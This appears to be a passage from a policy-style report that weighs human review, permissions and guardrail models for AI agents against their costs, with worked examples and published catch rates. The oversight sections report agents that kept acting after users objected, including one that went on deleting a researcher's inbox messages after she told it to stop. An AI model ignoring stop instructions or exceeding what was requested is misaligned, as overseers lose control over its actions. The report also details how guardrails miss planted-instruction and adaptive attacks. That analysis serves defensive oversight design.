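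The cost of review and the share of defects it catches also depend on each other. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, which costs roughly 5p at the phone company's £24 an hour. At that price, reviewing everything could pass the test. But Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A company can't assume that an eight-second review will catch as many defects as a careful one.

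### Can reviewers keep up?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues check before they enter the product) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

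The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more without comment. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Some rough measures of quality held steady. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, did not reverse a larger share of them, and showed no clear rise in bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate also becomes less informative once review is lenient. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out that losing human review did some harm. Automated review expanded at the same time,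 so the study can't show what would have happened without that expansion.

They also studied a single company that was eager to use AI and did not cap spending on the tools. Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

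A company applying the break-even rule should use the share of errors that reviewers catch at their planned workload. Reviewing all 100,000 of the phone company's requests would take about five full-time staff. If the company hired only two, each check would get two minutes instead of five.

### When is review worth little?

Reviewers can have enough time and still lack information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A reviewer may also rely on the same faulty record as the agent. Someone who checked the Sussex pension letters against the administrator's database would have approved every wrong address.

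Some reviewers lack the power to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents. In 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop the action. In another 42, someone tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control, most often because the agent carried on despite the user's objections. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A stop control should cut off the agent's access, because an agent may not follow an instruction to stop.

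Habit is another reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1 in 100 were bad. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

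### What makes review more valuable?

The company can ask for approval less often and choose the requests better. Yan tested this with a second group, who were asked to approve only ten of the 18 actions. A model picked the ten, which included all seven unrequested actions. This group had fewer actions to review but was no more accurate, blocking 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for participants who reviewed all 18.

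A third group wrote standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money, and mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. They saw about 11 requests on average but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but the result is a reason not to assume that people are more careful when they see fewer requests.

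People may scrutinise some kinds of request more than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans. One decision about a plan can also replace dozens about single steps, if the software then keeps the agent to the plan.

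Requests can also show the effect of an action, such as who will receive a file or how much money will leave an account. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. But a clearer display doesn't guarantee better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed each requirement of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants again caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, though those who caught one took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. When participants missed a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 before.

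Choosing skilled reviewers may help more. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Recent experience of failure may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people.

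A company could plant harmless test errors among real requests. This might keep reviewers alert, and it would let the company measure the share they catch at their normal workload. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend further measures, including rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions.

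### A minimum safeguard or a way to shift blame?

Some people treat a human in the loop as the minimum for any consequential AI system, and the EU's AI Act takes this view of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to override the system, decide not to use it, or halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 does not generally require them to approve every action.

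The main argument for this minimum is that no test can cover everything a flexible agent might do, so someone must be able to intervene when it does something unexpected. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, but object that current practice places almost the whole burden of oversight on users without giving them the means to carry it, and that long use of AI wears down the skills they need for it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". On this view, if a company knows its staff can't check 300 requests a day and still has them click "approve", the approvals mainly let it blame them when something goes wrong.

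Article 14 only partly answers the objection. Its duties fall on providers, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the deployer decides how many requests each reviewer handles.

HSE's approach addresses the concern about blame more directly, because the duty to control the risk stays with the company. If a tired reviewer approves a wrong cancellation, the company's safeguard has failed, much as if a machine guard had worn out. When it estimates the benefit of review, the company may count only the errors its reviewers catch. ALARP also supports the part of Article 14 that calls for a stop control, since a working one usually costs little, and that cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction only in unusual cases.

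The two sides differ most over an agent whose risk would be intolerable without a reviewer. Suppose the phone company's low-income customers face a 1 in 200 chance per year of a serious loss, five times the illustrative ceiling of 1 in 1,000. To bring the risk down to the ceiling, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors, which is more than they caught in any of the four studies. Unless the company can show that its own reviewers catch that many, it has to narrow the agent's permissions or withdraw it from that work.

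## When are guardrail models reasonably practicable?

A guardrail model is a second AI model that screens what an agent reads, writes or is about to do, and it can check every action. In tests, several have caught more than the 80% that the phone company would have needed its reviewers to catch.

### What a guardrail model checks

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks at two points. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a scanner reads what the agent's tools return, such as web pages, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A classifier then judges each risky action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. However, it also can't tell whether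 the agent looked up a job number or made it up. By contrast, the guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) receive the whole conversation, the available tools and the proposed calls.

When a guardrail model flags an action, the software can block it, ask a person, or only log it, which doesn't prevent the action. Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

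A fixed rule, such as a £100 cap on refunds, gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to apply, but it can't judge whether a customer really asked for what the agent is about to do. A guardrail model can attempt that judgement but may get it wrong. Many products combine the two. For example, *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, which detects attacks, checks actions against the agent's stated goal and scans code for security flaws.

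Claude Code applies fixed rules first, so actions that only read files never reach the classifier. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied seven. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so a company still has to narrow the agent's permissions first.

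### What it costs

A company can estimate the main sacrifice with this formula:

yearly cost = calls × price per call + false alarms × handling cost

Calls are the actions the guardrail screens. A false alarm is a harmless action that it flags, and the handling cost is what the company spends to resolve it, usually on a clerk's time.

Suppose an agent takes 200,000 actions a year and 200 of them are harmful. A guardrail model catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

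| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 199,800 |
| Flagged | 180 | 1,998 |
| Let through | 20 | 197,802 |

Only 180 of the 2,178 alarms are real, or about one in 12. Harmless actions are so common that even a 1% error rate on them produces far more alarms than the harmful actions do.

If each call costs 1.5p and each false alarm takes £2 of a clerk's time, the guardrail costs about £7,000 a year. The price per call is roughly the $0.019 per task that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) paid for the approver they built in *Shall We Approve?*. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must adopt the guardrail if the average harmful action costs customers more than about £13. Having people check all 200,000 actions would cost £400,000.

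This assumes that the clerk recognises every real alarm. If clerks caught only 54% of them, the rate for the technology staff who checked web answers, the guardrail and clerks together would stop 97 harmful actions rather than 180, and the threshold would rise to £24.

The company could instead block every flagged action without involving a clerk. Anthropic says a false alarm usually makes a coding agent retry just once. With a refund agent, a false alarm can deny a customer money they are owed. If each harmful action would cost a customer £50, the guardrail prevents £9,000 of harm. But if one in ten of the 1,998 false alarms meant a customer never received a £50 refund, customers would lose £9,990. HSE's test requires subtracting that loss, which leaves the guardrail with no net benefit.

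Delay is less of a problem for most office work. Wu and colleagues' approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, which matters more to a programmer waiting on hundreds of commands than to a company paying refunds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared models for a guardrail in live use, with median delays of 81 to 170 milliseconds, and rejected some smaller models because they blocked too much legitimate work.

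Providers have also reduced the computing that guardrail models need. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content in chats originally added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and *Exstill* (2026) reports that this is now roughly 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier that needs little computing screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Refusals on live traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. OpenAI still says that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use takes significant computing. Where the provider absorbs the price, as Anthropic now does for Claude Code's classifier on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, false alarms are the only burden left for the company to count.

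### How cautious should it be?

A guardrail that flags more actions catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Claude Code's quick first check missed 6.6% of harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. When a slower check re-examined the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

At these rates, the quick check alone would catch 187 of the 200 harmful actions in the example and raise about 17,000 false alarms. Both checks together would catch 166 and raise about 800. Using the quick check alone would stop 21 more harmful actions for £32,000 more of clerks' time, or about £1,560 for each extra action stopped. With a disproportion factor of 3, a company planning a new agent with both checks would have to switch to the quick check alone only if the average harmful action cost customers more than about £520.

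If the agent were already running without a guardrail, that would be the baseline. The quick check alone would then pass at about £66 per harmful action, and the company would have to choose it.

### Published results

Most published figures come from the guardrails' makers. One exception is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which gave several language models the text of proposed actions and asked whether to allow them. Another is a stress test by Ji and colleagues, who gave Claude Code deliberately vague requests; besthub.dev summarises it in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

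| Guardrail | Who measured it | Harmful test cases | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Its maker | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | Its maker | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | Same 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Its maker | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 89% | Not reported |
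| Claude Code auto mode | Outside researchers | 142 actions after vague requests | 19% | 19.8% of 111 actions |
| Codex Auto-review | Its maker | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% | At most 0.9% of reviewed actions |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | University researcher | 560 written test actions | 83% | 1.1% of 379 actions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | University researcher | The same 560 | 96% | 20% of 379 actions |

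The 83% in the first row comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The stress test's requests were meant to be hard, and fixed rules let 93 of the test's 253 actions through before the classifier could check them. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and Apollo Research, which Anthropic engaged to attack it, saw the miss rate fall from 12% to 7%.

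At the stress test's rates, the guardrail in the earlier example would catch 38 harmful actions, raise almost 40,000 false alarms and cost about £82,000. It would pass the cost test only if the average harmful action cost customers more than £720, compared with £13 at the rates assumed in that example.

A guardrail's detection and false-alarm rates also depend on what it checks. In *ToolSafe* (2026), GPT-4o used as a guardrail caught 96% of harmful tool calls that came mainly from malicious users, but only 60% in a test set built around planted instructions. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of AI-controlled robots, found that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the robot perceived and 18.4% when it checked the robot's plans.

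A guardrail with a high catch rate may still prevent little harm if the agent would rarely cause any without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack several coding agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's guardrail, Auto-review, made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

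Wu and colleagues measured the harm that remained with each guardrail in place. They ran a coding agent on 682 tasks with a built-in danger and on 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command launched a tool that destroyed files. Each of the 102 had a harmless version to check for false alarms.

| Guardrail | Harm in 682 tasks | Harm with hidden tools | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
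| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper (Wu and colleagues) | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Each system ran each task once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the auto mode row doesn't measure Anthropic's own version. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing in the hidden-tool tasks, which explains its perfect record on the harmless twins.

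The first four guardrails judge the text of a request or command. But the command "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the guardrail doesn't read. Caper runs the command in a sandbox, shows its approver what changed, and undoes the command if the approver objects. The Caper paper evaluated its own system, but it also tested the approver without that evidence, and the approver then blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Showing the effects raised the cost per task only from $0.017 to $0.019.

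### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Two guardrails that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% only if they make their mistakes independently.

Yang tested this on the 560 harmful actions. Two Claude models each missed 10.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of the models together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The median correlation between two models' misses (where 0 means unrelated) was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether Yang counted a request for human review as a catch. The correlation between the rules' misses and a model's was about zero.

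The rules have their own weakness. On cloud-computing tasks that nobody had written them for, they missed 52.9% of harmful actions.

In the earlier example, 20 harmful actions a year get past the guardrail. A second guardrail would stop 18 of them if the two guardrails' errors were independent, but about 10 at the rates Yang measured. Suppose the second guardrail also costs £7,000 and each harmful action costs customers £200. Its cost would be 1.9 times the benefit if errors were independent and 3.5 times the benefit at Yang's rates. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company could therefore refuse it at Yang's rates. Rules like Yang's would stop 17 or 18 of the harmful actions, probably for much less money.

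Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing vendors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models.

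Other tests found similar gaps. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents that sorted cases by urgency were both wrong in 13.4% of 82,332 cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), six safeguards under attack failed together in 6.3% of cases, compared with the 1.3% expected from their separate results.

People's errors can overlap with a guardrail's too. Anthropic's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

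These studies compared safeguards or agents with each other, but the same problem probably arises between an agent and its own guardrail. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An agent told to "clean up" some work can misread the request in the same way, and the guardrail then approves the kind of mistake the agent is likely to make.

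A company should therefore measure the guardrail's catch rate on its own agent's recorded errors. About 140 errors would be enough to estimate a rate near 90% to within five percentage points. The company can measure the false-alarm rate by running the guardrail on live work in logging-only mode, much as Cunningham and colleagues did before they let their classifiers block anything.

### Guardrails against deliberate attacks

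A guardrail catches fewer attacks when people adapt to it, so a catch rate measured on a fixed test set overstates its benefit against deliberate attacks. The company should estimate that benefit separately, using a lower catch rate.

Suppose attackers cause 50 of the 200 harmful actions, and the guardrail's catch rate for those 50 falls from 90% to 30%. The guardrail then stops 150 harmful actions instead of 180, and the threshold for adopting it rises only from £13 to about £16. But 50 harmful actions get through instead of 20, which could move the agent from the tolerable band into the intolerable one. Buying the guardrail can therefore be justified even when a company can't rely on it to stay below the ceiling.

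Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A guardrail would also leave the clinic's unrestricted email agent in the intolerable band, because only the judgement of two models, which may fail together, would prevent the worst disclosure.

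## How does the whole calculation run for one agent?

A control can pass the cost test by itself but fail it once cheaper controls are in place, so a company has to run the tests together. This example does that for an online retailer's refund agent. All the inputs are fictitious, so the results show how the method works, not what real controls achieve.

The agent handles 200,000 requests a year from 100,000 customers and refuses about 20,000 of those requests. It is already live, and only its instructions restrain it. The retailer must decide whether to keep it running and with which safeguards.

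| Error | Number a year | Loss each | Yearly loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | £40 | £40,000 | Customers |
| Data sent to the wrong person | 20 | £1,500 | £30,000 | Customers |
| Overpayments | 600 | £60 | £36,000 | The retailer |

Harm to others therefore starts at £70,000 a year. The disproportion factor multiplies only this harm, and the retailer subtracts avoided overpayments from the cost of a control.

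### Is the risk tolerable at all?

The retailer has to check the risk against the tolerability bands before it works out the costs. In the illustrative bands for financial loss, a £40 loss is slight for a customer who takes home £1,250 a month. The highest tolerable risk of a slight loss is 1 in 10 per customer per year, and a risk below 1 in 1,000 is broadly acceptable.

The agent wrongly refuses 0.5% of requests, so a customer who makes two a year has about a 1% chance of a wrong refusal in that year. But HSE's hypothetical person would be someone on a low income who makes perhaps 20 returns a year. That customer's chance is 9.5%, just under the ceiling.

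Privacy is a bigger problem. The agent can read home addresses and email anyone, so its risk is intolerable under the illustrative privacy bands, as it was for the clinic's agent. The retailer must limit where the agent can send messages, whatever that costs, or take it out of service.

### Permissions and the guardrail model

The new permissions let the agent open only the record of the customer it is serving, reply only to the address on file and pay only to the original card. They cost £12,000 a year, which covers £18,000 of set-up work spread over three years and £6,000 a year for upkeep and for clerks to handle the claims the agent can no longer finish. The permissions remove 90% of the wrong disclosures and halve the overpayments.

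The £18,000 saved on overpayments exceeds the cost of the permissions, so the retailer would have to introduce them whatever the disproportion factor, even if disclosures did no harm. If the retailer replaced the agent after one year, the whole set-up cost would fall in that year. The net cost would then be £6,000 to prevent £27,000 of harm, a ratio of 0.22.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this control does so well. Its formula for expected harm includes the chance of failure, the value at risk and the scope of what a system may change without a human. A company can therefore cut expected harm substantially by narrowing that scope, even if the agent fails just as often. The book also counts narrower authority as a cost, so the £12,000 includes the clerks' time.

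It also lists avoided penalties and greater trust among the benefits of governance, but the retailer leaves both out of its calculation. When HSE weighs the cost of a proposed regulation, it does not subtract gains from a better commercial reputation, or indirect savings from lower insurance premiums or civil damages. It does subtract the saving on premiums when an insurer links the lower premium directly to the safety measure.

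The retailer considers the guardrail model next. Screening 200,000 requests at 1.5p each costs £3,000, and 4,500 false alarms at £2 each for a clerk's time cost £9,000. The guardrail halves the wrong refusals and the remaining disclosures, and cuts the remaining overpayments by a fifth, which saves £3,600. Its net cost is £8,400 and it prevents £21,500 of harm to customers, so the ratio of cost to harm prevented is 0.39. If the retailer had considered the guardrail before the permissions, the guardrail's ratio would have been 0.14 and the permissions would still have paid for themselves, so the order does not matter for these two controls.

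### Human review

The errors that remain are mostly wrong refusals, which cause £20,000 of harm a year. A clerk can check a refusal before it goes out, at £4 a time, and catches 70% of the wrong ones. The retailer can have clerks check all 20,000 refusals or only 2,000 that account for half of the remaining harm, such as those where the customer's account conflicts with the delivery record.

| Control | Cost | Saving on overpayments | Harm to others prevented | Net cost ÷ harm prevented |
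|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | £12,000 | £18,000 | £27,000 | Below 0 |
| Guardrail model | £12,000 | £3,600 | £21,500 | 0.39 |
| Review of 2,000 refusals | £8,000 | – | £7,000 | 1.14 |
| Review of all 20,000 | £80,000 | – | £14,000 | 5.7 |
| Step from 2,000 to 20,000 | £72,000 | – | £7,000 | 10.3 |

Selective review costs slightly more than the harm it prevents, but ALARP still requires it at any disproportion factor of 2 or more. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, suggests that a measure with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2 or less may be compulsory even near the broadly acceptable band, because uncertainty can make a ratio of 2 hard to distinguish from 1.

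Full review is harder to judge. At a factor of 10, it passes when compared with the present situation, where its ratio is 5.7, but fails as an addition to selective review, where its ratio is 10.3. The lower ratio is an average over all 20,000 checks. The 2,000 selected checks prevent £3.50 of harm each, and the other 18,000 prevent 39p each.

### Which comparison does HSE's guidance support?

The wording suggests using the present situation as the baseline, as HSE usually does. The retailer must choose the option that leaves the least risk among those that pass the test against that baseline. For hazardous installations, HSE also says inspectors should judge every option, or combination of options, against the same baseline.

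HSE's advice to consider each location separately supports the same conclusion, because it is meant for measures that cost too much to apply everywhere. The retailer would therefore use selective review only if full review failed the ALARP test, and full review passes at a factor of 10.

UKOPA follows the same method in a fictional example about a rural gas pipeline. Laying protective slabs over the pipe costs £9,375 a year and has a ratio of 10.1. Replacing the pipe with a thicker one costs £25,000 a year and has a ratio of 24.9. UKOPA compares both with the pipeline as it stands. It rejects the thicker pipe without calculating its ratio relative to the slabs, which would be nearly 200.

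The hard part is deciding what to include in the baseline. If the retailer starts from the agent with no controls and treats all three as one package with full review, the net cost is £82,400 and the package prevents £62,500 of harm. The ratio is only 1.32, so full review would be required even at a factor of 2, because grouping it with the cheap controls obscures its own cost.

Using the same baseline, the agent with no controls, could also require the retailer to withdraw the agent. Suppose that going back to clerks would cost £500,000 a year after all savings and, on a generous assumption, would remove all the harm. The ratio of cost to harm removed would then be 7.1. That is below a factor of 10, so the retailer would have to go back to clerks, even though permissions, a guardrail and selective review together remove 79% of the harm for a net £10,400.

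It is more sensible to count the permissions and the guardrail as already in place, since both are required on any reading. ONR describes the test as weighing the sacrifice of "a further safety measure" against how much it could reduce risk, which suggests that each control must justify its own cost. But selective review is also required on any reading at a factor of 2 or more. If it is also counted as already in place, full review becomes the further measure and fails at 10.3.

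HSE's guidance does not remove this inconsistency, and the result can depend on timing. A retailer that introduced selective review last year could treat it as the present situation and decline to check the remaining refusals. A retailer with no review would have to check every refusal. Under HSE's rule for things not yet built, a retailer planning a new agent could start from selective review and also decline to check the rest.

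*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) supports the added-step comparison with a formula for the cost of overseeing an agent. The formula adds the cost of the agent's decisions, the extra cost of each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error in the decisions it makes alone. A company would choose the level of oversight with the lowest total. The retailer can apply a disproportion factor of 10 by setting the penalty at ten times the harm, and can add a penalty for the errors its reviewers miss.

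| Review | Cost of checks | Remaining wrong refusals × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| 2,000 refusals | £8,000 | £130,000 | £138,000 |
| All 20,000 | £80,000 | £60,000 | £140,000 |

Selective review has the lowest total cost by £2,000, which is consistent with the added-step ratio of 10.3 being slightly above 10. Minimising the total will always agree with the added-step test, because both depend on whether the next check is worth its cost. The published formula has no penalty for reviewers' mistakes. With perfect reviewers, full review would be cheapest, at £80,000 compared with £108,000 for selective review.

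Under HSE's wording, then, a retailer that adopts a factor of 10 should review every refusal. The added-step comparison is better economics, but a company can abuse it by installing a weak control first. To use it fairly, the company would have to show both ratios and look for options in between.

Such options often decide the question. Suppose 6,000 of the 18,000 unselected refusals account for £7,000 of the £10,000 of harm remaining in that group. Reviewing those 6,000 costs £24,000 and prevents £4,900 of harm, a ratio of 4.9, so at a factor of 10 the reviews are required on either comparison. Reviewing the last 12,000 would cost £48,000 and prevent £2,100 of harm, a ratio of about 23. This is strong evidence that checking them is a waste, although reviewing all 20,000 still passes the test when compared with the present situation.

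### Which factor?

HSE expects a factor of at least 10 at the boundary with the intolerable band and at least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable band. In between, it leaves the figure to professional judgement.

After the guardrail, the agent wrongly refuses 0.25% of requests. A customer who makes two requests a year has a 1 in 200 chance of a wrong refusal that year, which is nearer the bottom of the tolerable band and suggests a disproportion factor of perhaps 3 or 4. The frequent returner on a low income has a 1 in 20 chance, which is close to the top of the band and suggests a factor nearer 10. HSE's approach puts the most exposed person first, which favours the higher factor. However, the loss is small and the retailer can repay it if the customer complains, which favours a lower one.

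Ireland has a clearer rule for energy companies. According to UKOPA, the Irish regulator lets them refuse a measure only if the ratio is at least 2, and expects a robust justification if it is below 10. A retailer that borrowed this rule could refuse full review at a ratio of 5.7, but would need a robust justification.

### Changing the inputs

The 70% catch rate is optimistic. Human reviewers in the four studies caught between 13.6% and 59.6% of an agent's errors. At a 30% catch rate, the ratios for review more than double.

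| Case | Guardrail model | Review of 2,000 | Review of all | Added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 0.39 | 1.14 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Reviewers catch 30% | 0.39 | 2.7 | 13.3 | 24 |
| A disclosure costs £15,000 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Guardrail performs badly, and the retailer drops it | 9.6 | 0.57 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Multiplying the value of a disclosure by ten changes no decision about the existing controls. The permissions already save more than they cost, the guardrail passes easily, and reviewers look only at refusals. But one disclosure a year remains, and at a disproportion factor of 3 the retailer would now have to spend up to £45,000 a year on a further control to prevent it, up from £4,500.

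The last row uses the worst published result for a guardrail, from the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. At that catch rate and false alarm rate, the retailer's guardrail would cost nearly £82,000 a year, and a retailer with a factor of 3 could reject it. But more wrong refusals would then reach the clerks, and review of all 20,000 refusals would pass at 2.9. A poor guardrail can therefore make human review compulsory.

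The factor changes the outcome as follows, with full review judged against the present situation.

| Disproportion factor | Review due if clerks catch 70% | Harm to others left | Review due if clerks catch 30% | Harm to others left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 refusals | £14,500 | None | £21,500 |
| 3 | 2,000 refusals | £14,500 | 2,000 refusals | £18,500 |
| 10 | All refusals | £7,500 | 2,000 refusals | £18,500 |

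Several of these results are too close to the threshold to rely on. If clerks caught 73% of wrong refusals instead of 70%, the added step's ratio would fall below 10 and the step would pass. UKOPA calls its own ratio of 10.1 borderline and tells the operator to check that every assumption is adequate and errs on the side of safety. HSE wants a wider margin where the inputs may be out by a factor of 3 or more.

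By that standard, deciding against full review at a factor of 3 needs some defence, since the ratio of 5.7 is less than twice the factor. The weak point is the £40 estimate of harm, because the 70% catch rate already favours review. If a wrongly refused customer also loses time or pays an overdraft fee, and the true harm is £80, the ratio falls to 2.9 and the retailer must review every refusal.

### What the approval record should contain

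If the retailer chooses a factor of 3 and reviews 2,000 refusals, the remaining harm to others is £14,500 a year, from about 325 wrong refusals (£13,000) and one disclosure (£1,500). The retailer still loses £14,400 to overpayments, which it can accept on its own behalf.

*Belief at Risk* (2026) expresses this kind of result as a single number, the effectiveness of the controls, written κ:

residual risk = (1 − κ) × risk before controls

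For the retailer, κ is about 0.79. This figure is useful to a board comparing many agents, but it averages a 95% cut in harm from disclosures and a 67.5% cut in harm from refusals. *Belief at Risk* also offers a version with a separate κ for each kind of risk. Neither version includes the cost of controls, so the retailer cannot use κ to decide whether to add another control.

ONR expects nuclear operators to document every option they considered, including partial options and combinations, to start with the safest, and to justify their choice. No law requires a separate ALARP document, but a court would ask for the evidence. A retailer that voluntarily applies ALARP to a refund agent doesn't have to defend its decision in court this way, but whoever approves the agent needs the same information.

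| Entry | What the retailer would write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refund requests only; replies to the address on file; payments to the original card |
| Band | Tolerable; the most exposed customer has a 1 in 31 chance of a wrong refusal each year |
| Safest option | No agent; £500,000 a year to prevent at most £14,500 of harm, a ratio of 34; refused |
| Controls adopted | Permissions, guardrail model, review of 2,000 refusals |
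| Controls refused | Review of all refusals; 5.7 against the present situation, 10.3 as an added step |
| Disproportion factor | 3, because the losses are small and repayable; at 10, full review would be due |
| Weakest inputs | Reviewers' catch rate, the guardrail's false alarms, the true harm of a wrong refusal |
| Harm left | £14,500 a year to customers, £14,400 to the retailer |
| Approval | The name of the person who accepts the remaining risk, and the date of the next review |

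The entry on refused controls matters most, because a reader who disagrees with the factor can see at once what would change. It should also include options nobody has costed yet. The retailer could add a line to every refusal telling the customer how to reach a clerk. If one in ten wrongly refused customers used it and got their money, the line would prevent £1,300 of harm a year. At a factor of 3, the retailer would have to add it if it cost £3,900 a year or less, including the clerks' time for customers whose claims were rightly refused.

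## What counts as good practice for agents, and when must the judgement be redone?

The retailer had to estimate every figure for its refund agent because no one had told it which controls were enough. A lathe owner rarely needs such a calculation because fitting a guard is already good practice.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), which guides inspectors, sets the conditions a common control must meet to count as good practice. A good practice must take account of the risk and of what the controls cost and achieve. It must rely as far as possible on removing hazards and on engineering, and as little as possible on procedures. It must also have a clear scope, either written down or set by well-defined industry practice.

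### Does any source qualify yet?

Approved codes of practice carry the most weight with British courts. If a company is prosecuted and has not followed the relevant code, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in another way. HSE has not approved a code for agents, and its guidance on AI is still only planned.

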